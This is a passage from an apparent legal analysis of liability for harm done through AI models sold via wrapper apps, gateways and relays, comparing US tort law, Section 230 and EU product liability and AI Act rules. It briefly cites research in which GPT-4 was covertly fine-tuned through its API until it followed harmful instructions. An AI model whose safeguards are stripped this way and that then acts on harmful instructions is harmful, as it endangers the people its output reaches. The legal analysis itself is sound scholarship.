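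Their strict liability count is a poor fit for harm that came through a wrapper app, though. It describes Grok's own app, a product that the public gets from Apple's and Google's app stores and uses as intended. The perpetrator used a different app. If that app was the product, xAI supplied a component of it, as a tyre company supplies a carmaker.

Under Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the maker of a component is liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations. In the first, the component is itself defective and its defect causes the harm. In the second, the component is sound, but its maker plays a substantial role in building it into the product, and the combination is defective and causes the harm. Selling a component that somebody else uses badly is not enough. According to the official commentary, neither is making a component to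 the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice about it.

The first way depends on what counts as a defect in a general-purpose model. A model that writes a convincing bank letter on request is doing what most of its customers want, so the letter-app case would probably fail here. An image model that readily undresses children is different, because almost no legitimate customer needs that. The plaintiffs also claim that a model that can make sexual images of adults cannot reliably be stopped from making them of children. If expert witnesses support that claim, the defect was in the model before any app developer used it.

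Victims have another argument under California law. In *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties* (2016), the state's supreme court refused to apply the component rule to suppliers whose metals had allegedly injured a foundry worker as he melted and cast them. The alleged injuries came from using the raw materials themselves, not from a finished product that someone else had designed. A victim could similarly argue that the model itself caused the harm if the reseller's wrapper is a single text box that adds almost nothing to it.

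The second way has come before a court in an AI case. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose founders had developed chatbot technology at Google. In written evidence to a Senate committee, Garcia (2025) described a memory function that builds a psychiatric profile of children who use such apps. She sued the app company, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Google argued that it had not made or distributed the app.

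In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including the product claims against Google. She held that Google would be liable as a component maker if, as Garcia alleged, it took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. She also allowed the aiding and abetting claim against Google, because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google knew of the dangers. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

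Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. There was no trial, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling, in which one judge decided only whether the allegations were adequate under Florida law. There has been no finding in the case that either company did anything wrong.

Garcia also alleged that Google did much more than sell access to a model, citing shared technology, shared personnel and financial support. A provider that sells API keys on standard terms takes no part in designing the letter app. The case may matter more for a provider that helps a favoured customer adapt its model, or sends engineers to work on the customer's product. OpenAI's approval rule falls between these cases because it requires gateways to match OpenAI's safeguards. A court would probably see that as policing a customer rather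 than designing its product, but no court has decided the point.

Stability AI faces the first kind of component claim, and the best evidence against it may be the second version of its own model, Stable Diffusion. That version had stronger protections against sexual images, and users disliked it. The plaintiffs allege that the company then removed protections to win them back. If they are right, Stability AI had already released a safer design, so they need not speculate about whether one was possible. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* also reports that a 2023 Stanford study found abuse images in the company's training data. The company calls any suggestion that safety is not a top priority "categorically wrong". It can also argue that app developers routinely retrain open-weight models, so safeguards built into the original might not have survived in the app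 on the perpetrator's phone.

### Trusting the business in the middle

Suppliers of dangerous materials can sometimes use the bulk-supplier or sophisticated-intermediary defence, which seems to fit sales through resellers. A company that sells a chemical by the tanker-load cannot label every bottle its buyers later fill, so courts sometimes let it rely on the buyer to warn people further down the chain.

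The leading California case is *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016). Special Electric arranged supplies of asbestos for Johns-Manville, which made pipe from it, and William Webb developed cancer after handling the pipe at work. The California Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn if it either warns the buyer adequately or sells to a buyer that already knows of the specific danger, and if it also actually and reasonably relies on that buyer to pass the warning on. Courts weigh how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could practically have warned people itself. Special Electric lost, in part because it had not shown that it relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone.

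The defence covers only warnings, and a warning would have been useless in both cases, because the forger knows that his letter is fraudulent and the teenagers never used the app. The defence also does not cover a claim that the model itself was defectively designed. A provider would have to persuade a court to extend it to safeguards in general, arguing that the provider reasonably left it to the business dealing with users to check them.

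If courts did extend it, the two steps in *Webb* would separate the routes fairly well. A provider that reviews a gateway, checks that it has staff to handle complaints and follows up when complaints go unhandled can show that it actually relied on the gateway and had reason to. OpenAI's position with the letter app is harder to defend. The app company has promised that its users will obey the rules, but since November 2022 OpenAI has not reviewed ordinary apps before they go live. A court could find it unreasonable to rely on that promise without checking, at least for the more dangerous uses. The defence fails for a relay, because a provider cannot rely on a business it doesn't know exists.

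### What contracts can move

Providers' contracts shift the cost of a lawsuit in two main ways. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year. An indemnity, like the one the letter-app company gives OpenAI, is a promise to cover the other party's losses if an outsider sues.

Suppose a victim like one of the Tennessee plaintiffs wins $1 million for distress in California, and the jury puts 70 per cent of the responsibility on the perpetrator, 20 per cent on the app company and 10 per cent on the provider. In an ordinary negligence case, each defendant owes only its own share of damages for distress, so the provider pays $100,000. If the verdict is for a defective product, California courts generally hold the companies that supplied it liable together for their combined share, so the provider can have to pay $300,000 if the app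 company has vanished. A victim therefore has good reason to prefer product liability when the reseller cannot pay. In both cases, only the perpetrator owes the remaining $700,000, which the victim will probably never collect.

The contract between the provider and the app company matters only after the victim has collected her damages. If the provider paid the $300,000 and the app company promised an indemnity, the provider can demand the money back, but if the app company has only $20,000, the provider is left $280,000 short. If the app company paid the whole $300,000 instead, it may seek contribution from the provider. If the contract caps such claims at a year's fees and the app company pays $300 a month, it can recover at most $3,600. The contract doesn't change the victim's rights, because she didn't sign it.

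An indemnity from a relay operator who registered under a false name is worthless. When the operator uses a stolen key, the provider's only indemnity comes from the customer whose key was stolen, and enforcing it would make one victim pay for harm done to another.

Some victims may have agreed to the provider's terms. In the separate San José suit, three of the four plaintiffs are X users, and xAI argued that they had agreed to sue only in Texas by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use X. The fourth is not said to be an X user. The argument concerned only where they could sue, but it shows that a provider with a large consumer service may have contracts with many of the people its model harms, while a provider that sells only to businesses has far fewer.

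Providers can also sue users directly. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, xAI has sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making abuse images with Grok, the first such case. The provider must be able to identify the user, so this option suits Grok's own app better than a reseller chain. Few people facing prison for such crimes could pay a large judgment.

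### New statutes and the fight over pre-emption

California has changed the general rules slightly. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Its wording covers the provider, a wrapper that altered the model and the business that used it. Defendants may still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault. In a reseller case, the provider would naturally argue that a human criminal caused the harm and that the provider could not have known, and AB 316 still allows that defence. The law would matter more if an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, had emailed the forged letter without anyone asking it to.

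AB 621, a second California law that took effect on the same day, is more relevant here. It expands liability for sexual deepfakes to people who knowingly help a service that makes them. A company that supplies a service a deepfake site needs to operate is presumed to be helping knowingly if it continues for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the site does. A victim who can identify the provider behind a "nudify" app, which makes fake nudes from ordinary photographs, could thus put that provider on notice. The law does little when nobody knows which model the app runs on, as the Tennessee case shows.

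Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, creates liability for making available a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a real person's likeness or voice without permission. A nudify app could well fit that description, but a general image model probably would not, so the statute tends to cover the reseller and not the model provider.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about safety. A deployer, meaning a business that uses someone else's system, would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, so those terms would no longer leave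 a small wrapper to bear the cost of a fault in the model. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and remains a proposal.

The Trump administration, by contrast, has tried to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and asked officials to draft federal legislation that would override (pre-empt) them. The White House's recommendations to Congress, published in March 2026, include barring states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

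If Congress enacted that sentence and courts read it broadly, it could end most state-law claims on all four routes, since the direct wrongdoer in each is a third party. Courts could also read it more narrowly, because "penalise" may refer to fines and not to compensation, and the same recommendations would preserve general state laws that protect children and prevent fraud. Ordinary negligence and product claims might survive under such general laws, while AB 621, which targets deepfake services, would be more exposed. The sentence would not affect claims under Masha's Law, which are federal. An executive order cannot repeal a state's tort law, so unless Congress acts, the Tennessee plaintiffs can keep pursuing their state claims alongside the federal ones.

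## The European Union's rules for makers of components and AI models

European Union legislators have decided that an AI app is a product, while American judges are still working that out case by case. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. Governments must write its rules into national law, so a victim will sue under French or German law, for example. Those laws should largely match, because governments generally may not make them stricter or laxer than the directive.

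An app or model already on the market stays under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product. This exception will soon matter less because providers release new models every few months, and each is a new product. An old model also counts as a new product after a "substantial modification", roughly an unforeseen change in what it does that also makes it more dangerous.

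### How a claim works

Software is a product under Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The directive's recitals, explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret it, count AI systems as software and treat a program in the cloud like one on the user's phone. But information is not a product, so a reader cannot bring a product claim over the contents of an e-book. OpenAI could argue that a forged letter is information too. The victim would reply that her complaint is about the software that wrote the letter, a distinction close to the one Judge Conway drew in the Garcia case.

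The letter app cannot write anything without OpenAI's model, so the model is a component of the app. The app company is the manufacturer because it sells the app under its own name. Article 8 makes the manufacturer liable for a defective product. The maker of a component is also liable if the component caused the defect and the manufacturer included the component or agreed to its inclusion.

The component maker's consent is not a condition of liability. An app company that bought its access from a relay still chose the model, so OpenAI could be liable even if it had forbidden the sale. OpenAI would then argue that it never placed this product on the market. The recitals link that defence to products that leave the manufacturing process against the maker's will, which fits a stolen key better than a relay account that OpenAI opened itself.

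A component maker also escapes liability if it proves that the fault lies in the finished product's design or in its manufacturer's instructions. American component law often reaches the same result, but the victim has the burden of proof there. In Europe, a provider would have to prove, for example, that its model forged letters only because the app's hidden instructions told it never to refuse. A provider that runs its own model also can't escape liability by arguing that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect is in software it still controls.

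The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose this evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its role in the harm, if she shows that it is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

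The presumptions concern defect and causation, so a victim must still identify the model's maker. Article 9 covers only evidence held by a party to the case. Someone who sues an app company cannot use Article 9 to obtain xAI's logs unless she also sues xAI, which requires plausible grounds for thinking that the app ran on Grok. The Tennessee plaintiffs would have had the same trouble in a European court. A court also can't order a company to disclose logs it never kept, although it can presume a defect if the law required the product to keep them.

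The EU's rules on payment are much harsher on providers than California's. In the earlier example, a victim wins 1 million for distress and the provider bears 10 per cent of the responsibility. In California the provider would owe her $100,000 in a negligence case, or up to $300,000 in a product case. Under Articles 12 and 13 of the directive, a provider whose model was defective owes her the full €1 million, because each liable company owes the whole sum and a third party's act does not reduce it. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security flaw, so this evidently includes criminal acts. The provider can try to recover money from the others, but if the app company has only €20,000 and the perpetrator has nothing, the provider bears the remaining €980,000. European courts usually award much less than €1 million for distress, but the same rule applies to smaller sums.

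Under Article 15, neither a contract nor a national cap can limit what a company owes the victim. The app company's promise to indemnify OpenAI still holds between the two companies.

### When the maker is abroad or unknown

Suppose a company in Istanbul uses an American company's image model to build an app that undresses people in photographs, and sells it through an app store. A boy in Lyon uses the app on a classmate, and her doctor diagnoses her with depression. If the app is defective, she has several possible defendants under Article 8.

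| Possible defendant | When it is liable | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| The app's maker | Whenever the app is defective | Liable, but hard to collect from |
| The model's maker | If the model caused the app's defect | Liable if she can identify it |
| An importer | If the maker is outside the EU | Any EU firm that first brought the app or the model to market there; perhaps nobody |
| The maker's authorised representative | If the maker is outside the EU | The Istanbul company may have none, but the American company should have one |
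| A fulfilment service | If the EU has no importer or representative | Probably nobody, since the definition covers storing, packing, addressing and dispatching |
| A distributor | If she can identify nobody above in the EU and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month | Any firm that resells the app |
| An online platform | On the same terms as a distributor, if it appears to be the seller or to control the seller | Perhaps the app store |

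The representative may be the most useful defendant. Article 54 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, by written mandate, before it puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. Most open-source models are exempt. The directive defines an authorised representative as someone in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for a manufacturer. A representative appointed under Article 54 fits that definition, so the girl could probably sue the American company's representative for her whole loss. No court has decided this, and a firm that agreed only to handle a provider's dealings with regulators would surely contest it.

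The large American providers also have European subsidiaries that contract with European customers, and a court might treat these subsidiaries as importers. But that may not help the girl, because the Istanbul company could have bought its access directly from the American parent.

Liability is harder to determine for app stores. A store that acts as an importer or distributor is liable like any other importer or distributor. If it only brings buyers and sellers together, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, may protect it from liability. It loses that protection if an average consumer would think the store itself, or a trader under its control, was supplying the app. Even then, it can avoid liability by naming a responsible company in the EU within a month.

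Under the one-month rule, a distributor, including an unvetted reseller, is liable in place of the manufacturer only if it cannot say within a month where its product came from. If an app's French distributor named a gateway, and the gateway named a cloud company, the victim might need three months to identify the model's maker. She would not lose her claim by waiting, because the three-year time limit starts only when she knows, or should know, who is liable. Claims are generally cut off ten years after the product reached the market.

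The rule gives honest resellers a good reason to record which models they sell and who supplied them. A relay that sells to Europeans would count as a distributor too, but an anonymous operator can ignore the victim's letter, and she is unlikely to collect anything from him. The rule also only lets people trace a product back to its source, so it would not help anyone find the boy in Lyon or the man with the forged bank letter.

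### Harm that the directive leaves out

The retired teacher would do no better under these rules than in California. Article 6 covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. According to the recitals, a purely financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination does not by itself create liability. If the fraud made the teacher ill, she could claim for the illness and resulting costs such as therapy. She could not claim her lost savings, because the illness did not cause that loss.

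The girl in Lyon can claim because a doctor diagnosed her with depression. Humiliation alone would not be enough. Businesses cannot claim, which excludes the bank whose name the forger used and any company that gets a huge bill after someone steals its API key.

Misuse is a more serious obstacle, even for people with the right kind of injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it. Under the recitals, this includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or a child's behaviour. But a passage in the recitals on obvious malfunctions limits unintended uses to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which would exclude forgery because it is unlawful, though predictable. A victim could reply that the passage is about something else and that Article 7 requires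 courts to weigh all the circumstances. The provider still has the better argument in the letter-app case, as it does in America, because most customers want convincing letters.

Image models are different because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, prohibits companies from marketing AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, a week before the new product liability rules begin to apply. It covers systems built for that purpose, as well as systems that can readily produce such images if this is foreseeable and the company has not put reasonable safeguards in place. Companies must allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" when they design those safeguards.

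The ban probably counts as a mandatory safety requirement. If it does, a victim who proves a breach also benefits from the presumption that the product was defective, and the girl in Lyon would have a strong claim against the Istanbul company. Her claim against the American provider would be weaker, because the ban covers AI systems, and under the Act a model becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A provider that sold only API access would argue that the app company had made the system, though it could not argue this about its own chat app.

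### How the AI Act divides the work

The AI Act imposes duties on companies whether or not anyone has been hurt. It treats OpenAI as the provider of a general-purpose model and the letter-app company as a "downstream provider", whose own system uses that model.

Under Article 53, OpenAI must keep technical documents ready for regulators. It must also give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum this information must cover, including the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy and the technical means of connecting the model to other software. Article 53 does not require the letter-app company to tell OpenAI who its users are, or require OpenAI to ask.

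Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure and test it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. Systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights that can spread "at scale across the value chain", so the provider cannot disregard misuse merely because it happens in someone else's app.

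A code of practice, published in July 2025 and signed by most of the large American providers, explains how to meet these duties. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code suggests, but does not require, limiting API access to vetted users. A provider worried about bioweapons might therefore vet its gateways, but a few hundred forged bank letters are probably too small a matter for Article 55. Providers can use the code as evidence that they comply, but following it does not create a legal presumption in their favour.

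Under Article 25, a reseller also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk AI system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk use such as recruitment. If an employment agency starts using the letter app to rank job applicants, for example, the agency takes on the provider's duties for that use and the letter-app company no longer has them. The company must still give the agency documents, warn it of known failures and allow it to run tests, unless the company had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. In July, the European Union spelled out this duty to help in a regulation that also postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

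Article 25 does not mention general-purpose models. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that it should apply to them by analogy, because one of the Act's recitals refers to companies that modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵, far more than a typical wrapper company could afford.

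A company can do a lot of damage below that threshold. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training, and another study in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through its API until it acted on harmful instructions. Hacker and Holweg would keep the threshold because it draws a clear line, but add a simple risk assessment. Under their test, a firm that fine-tuned a chatbot on hate speech would become a provider however little computing power it used. Their rule seems better for resellers, although a firm that wants to remove safeguards is unlikely to assess itself honestly.

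Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. But a manufacturer's control extends to changes that it authorises. If a customer fine-tunes GPT through OpenAI's own service, OpenAI has authorised the change and carried it out on its own computers. As Articles 4 and 11 are worded, OpenAI therefore could not escape liability by showing that the defect arose from the fine-tuning. This gives providers a strong reason to inspect customers' training examples.

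That reading is hard to reconcile with Hacker and Holweg's proposal to divide liability by running the same tests on the original and modified models. If only the modified version gave harmful answers to a significant extent, only the company that modified it would be liable. The method is sensible when both versions are available, but the result would be meaningless if a relay had secretly substituted another model.

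### Who enforces the Act, and what victims have left

The European Commission has sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise most wrappers. Since July, the AI Office has also supervised most systems that a company builds on its own model. It therefore supervises Grok's own app, while a national authority generally supervises an unrelated company's app that runs on Grok. When harm comes through a reseller, there may be no single regulator responsible for the whole case.

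The letter-app company can complain to the AI Office about OpenAI, and a victim can complain to a national authority about the app. Neither complaint leads to compensation, because the AI Act gives victims no right to damages and fines go to public budgets.

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims bring claims based on fault, including for losses that product liability does not cover. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty had led to what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Hacker and Holweg call this potentially hasty and warn that some victims will find it impossible to prove fault in a complicated chain of companies. They are right about the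 difficulty, but the proposal would have done little for the teacher, who could not have used the new disclosure rules because a letter-writing app is not a high-risk system.

Victims must therefore rely on national tort law, which differs from country to country. The most relevant precedent that Hacker and Holweg discuss is a 2013 judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice about Google's autocomplete feature, which had suggested defamatory search terms after people's names. The court held that Google had to take reasonable steps once it knew about such a suggestion. Hacker and Holweg believe the same principle applies to language models. A victim who knows which provider to notify could use it to stop further harm, but it would not compensate her for harm done before the provider knew.

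A breach of the AI Act might also support a claim. Under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, for example, people can recover damages when someone breaks a law meant to protect them as individuals. Hacker and Holweg think the Act clearly qualifies because it aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Their argument is convincing for the ban on sexual images, which protects the people in the pictures. It is less convincing for Article 53, which requires providers to give information to app companies, or for Article 55, which deals with risks to society as a whole.

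The teacher's chances could depend on where she lives, because the law of the country where the loss occurred normally applies. German law generally does not compensate a purely financial loss caused by carelessness unless a protective law covers it. French law has no such general bar, so a teacher in France could sue OpenAI for fault. She would still have to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness helped the forger take her savings.

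## Platform safe harbours and whether a model provider fits them

A victim who can prove her case under ordinary tort law may still lose, because legislators have given online companies defences against claims over what their users do. The main ones are Section 230 of the American Communications Decency Act, section 512 of the American Copyright Act, and the rules on intermediaries in the EU's Digital Services Act. Legislators designed them for companies that carry or store other people's material. A model provider receives other people's requests but generates the answers itself, which is the main reason it is hard to say whether these defences cover it.

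### Section 230 and the question of authorship

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". If a man posts a libel on Facebook, his victim can sue him but not Meta, which owns Facebook. Meta keeps this defence even if it knows about the post and leaves it up.

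A defendant claiming Section 230 immunity must establish three things, which Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* lists from a state court's ruling on Instagram. It must run or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and someone else must have supplied that information. OpenAI's API would easily meet the first requirement, because the statute's definition covers almost any system that gives many users access to a server. The second depends on how the victim frames the claim. The Massachusetts court refused to protect Meta from claims that Instagram's design injures children, and a victim could likewise sue OpenAI over missing safeguards in a model. OpenAI would reply that a safeguard against forged letters is a publisher's decision about which text to release.

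Authorship is the harder part for OpenAI. The statute treats as a content provider anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, so a service can lose protection for text that a user helped to write. The leading interpretation of "development" comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The site matched people looking for shared housing. It made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to decide which listings people saw, which fair-housing groups called unlawful discrimination. The court held that the site had helped to develop the answers because it had contributed materially to what made them allegedly illegal. The site kept its immunity for a comments box in which users could write whatever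 they liked.

A service can give other kinds of help without losing its immunity. The court explained that a site can correct a user's spelling, but that it contributes to the libel if it deletes the word "not" from a sentence denying a theft.

The forged bank letter contains text of several origins, and the *Roommates.com* test treats them differently.

| Part of the letter | Who composed it | Section 230 protection for OpenAI |
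|---|---|---|
| The bank's name and an account number, exactly as the man typed them | The man | Yes |
| The man's own demand for money, with the grammar corrected | The man, in substance | Probably |
| A new paragraph about a security breach, urging the teacher to move her savings today | The model | Probably not |
| A standard closing line that the app adds to every letter | The app company | Yes |
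| A threatening paragraph that the model wrote because the app's hidden instructions asked for urgency | The model, on the app company's instructions | Probably not |

The teacher would sue over the lie that made her send the money. If the man had written the whole lie and the model had only tidied it up, OpenAI would probably be immune under Section 230. But he is more likely to describe what he wants in a sentence or two and let the model supply the details that make the letter believable. OpenAI's best reply is that the letter is illegal because it impersonates the bank, which was his idea. Section 230's words "in whole or in part" weaken that reply, because they allow more than one party to be responsible for creating the same letter.

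The app company can also invoke Section 230, and it has a better case than OpenAI because another company's model wrote the letter. If its hidden instructions cover only tone and layout, a court could treat the app company as passing on someone else's text. If they tell the model to sound like a bank's fraud department, the app company has contributed to the deception. OpenAI gains little by pointing to those instructions, because they do not make the app company the author of the model's sentences.

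### What judges have decided about generated text

Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in northern California considered AI-written scam text in *Bouck v. Meta* on 24 March 2026. Swindlers had advertised WhatsApp groups on Facebook and Instagram, then used the groups to persuade investors to buy a nearly worthless Chinese stock. The investors alleged that the swindlers had used Meta's own advertising tools, including Advantage+ Creative, which rewrites and illustrates ads with generative AI.

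*No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes the judge's account of a test in which a Reuters journalist asked Meta's tool for an ad offering returns of 10 per cent a week. One result opened "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a steady income from a "proven system". The judge attributed that language to Meta because the journalist had not come up with it. According to Tushnet's *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), a service may structure the information that users provide but may not create the information itself.

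On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a companion case about similar scams. The plaintiffs there complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, and Seeborg held that Section 230 protects neutral tools for distributing what scammers write themselves. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests one reading of *Bouck*, that the immunity covers a model repeating a user's material verbatim but not anything the model adds. On that reading, the immunity does not cover the invented security breach in the teacher's letter.

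*Bouck* also bears on whether a provider knows about a fraud, which the teacher would have to prove to sue OpenAI for aiding and abetting. Meta argued that it had not known what the ads contained because software reviewed them. Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not plead ignorance because of it. He added that Meta might have learned of the fraud even earlier, when a swindler typed the request. Goldman fairly calls this superficial, because the judge never worked out when a machine's processing counts as a company's knowledge. If processing were enough, OpenAI would know about every sample forgery that a bank's training department requests. The judge's inference also depended on the ads being so preposterous that a glance would have exposed them, which is not true of a competent forged letter. The ruling better supports the idea that forty flags from OpenAI's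 own filters would put the company on notice.

The investors ultimately lost in June, when Seeborg held that federal securities law bars state-law suits like theirs over false statements that lead people to buy shares. Another judge in the same district applied his reasoning to two similar cases in July. The teacher bought no shares, so that rule would not stop her. But the March ruling decided only whether the investors' allegations were adequate, and no appeals court has reviewed it.

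Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, think the March ruling was wrong. Courts in California have protected tools that suggest keywords to advertisers, even where the company knew that some advertisers were dishonest, because the tools work the same way for everyone. They would protect generative tools too, because these also depend on what the user types and work the same way whatever the user's purpose. They also object that Seeborg treated Meta as the creator of the ads when he could have called it a contributor. Someone who assists a wrong is usually liable only if they knew about it, while a creator may be liable without knowledge, for example under the federal law on false advertising.

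The argument from neutrality does not fit the statute well. The definition depends on who is responsible for creating the information, and a tool can treat all its users alike while writing every word they receive. The *Roommates.com* comments box was neutral in a different sense, since the site wrote nothing in it. The worry about creators is stronger, but losing immunity does not make a company liable. The teacher would still have to prove a wrong under state law, and writing a letter for a customer is not a wrong in itself.

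Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argue that liability depends on how a company has built its system, and reject both blanket immunity and broad liability. They work through several designs. A system that may only quote passages from its sources repeats other people's words, much as a search engine does. A plain language model predicts one word after another and can produce an accusation that appears nowhere in its training data. Other designs look up documents before answering, or learn from people's ratings of earlier answers, which gives the company more influence over the output.

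They are mainly concerned with the incentives each rule creates for engineers. A rule that protected only quotation, for instance, might lead a company to quote a dangerous recipe word for word when a cautious summary would be safer. They want the law to reward specific investments in safety, which a yes-or-no immunity cannot do. This argument is persuasive as policy, but judges have to apply the 1996 definition, which leaves them little room to grant more immunity to a provider with better filters.

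Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer in Oklahoma, told Fortune (2025) that courts would continue to extend Section 230 immunity as far as possible. Senator Hawley proposed a bill to exclude AI companies from the immunity, but it failed when Senator Ted Cruz objected. However, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that the immunity would not cover AI-generated content, according to GZERO Media. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that judges are increasingly reluctant to apply it early in cases about generative AI.

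Google did not raise Section 230 when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss a libel suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, who alleges that its chatbots invented rape accusations, criminal convictions and an ex-wife. Google argued instead that he had not adequately alleged damage, publication to others, or "actual malice", meaning that it knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility that they were. The judge rejected all three arguments on 24 July 2026 (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Delaware Superior Court). Google may have planned to raise Section 230 later, but companies usually lead with a defence that would end the whole case.

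In *California v. Meta*, decided in August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot immediately appeal a ruling that denies it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that smaller services without Meta's money will have to pay for long lawsuits. In a reseller chain, that cost would hurt a small gateway far more than OpenAI.

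### Copyright's notice-and-removal system

Section 512, which Congress enacted in 1998, protects online companies only if they meet certain obligations. It covers only copyright claims, so it would not help OpenAI against the teacher, but legislators could copy its design. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) lists four protected activities: carrying traffic, keeping temporary copies, hosting users' material, and linking to material elsewhere.

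A host must remove infringing material promptly when the owner complains or the host otherwise learns of it. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. To be protected for any of the four activities, a company must also adopt and reasonably implement a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". Companies do not have to look for infringement, and courts have held that only knowledge of specific infringing items triggers the duty to remove them.

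A model provider fits none of the four safe harbours comfortably. Hosting means storing material at a user's direction, whereas OpenAI's computers compose the letter and send it back. The protection for carrying traffic requires the material to pass through unchanged, but the provider's service is to turn a request into a letter. A gateway that forwards requests and answers unchanged has a better claim to that protection.

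The notice system also does little for a victim of a forged letter. A video site can take down a pirated film, but by the time the teacher complains, she already has the letter and nothing remains on OpenAI's computers for the company to remove. The letter carries no account number, so her complaint can't identify the account either. The useful part of section 512 here is therefore the repeat-infringer policy, under which the provider would shut out customers who keep causing harm.

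Relay operators can evade that policy because it applies to "subscribers and account holders", and an operator can open a new account within minutes. In *Corbis v. Amazon* (2004), the photo agency Corbis complained that sellers whom Amazon had removed for infringement came back under other names. The federal court in Seattle held that Amazon's policy did not have to be perfect, and that Corbis had not shown a reasonable method that would have kept them out. If courts applied the same standard to AI, a provider that closed a relay's account and unknowingly opened another for the same operator could keep its protection, but it would lose that protection if it readmitted the operator knowingly. The internet company Cox Communications routinely reactivated customers soon after terminating them, which helped to persuade an appeals court in 2018 that it had no real policy.

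A better rule would apply to the person behind the accounts, but the provider would then have to identify that person, and Section 512 doesn't require companies to check anyone's identity.

### Cox v. Sony

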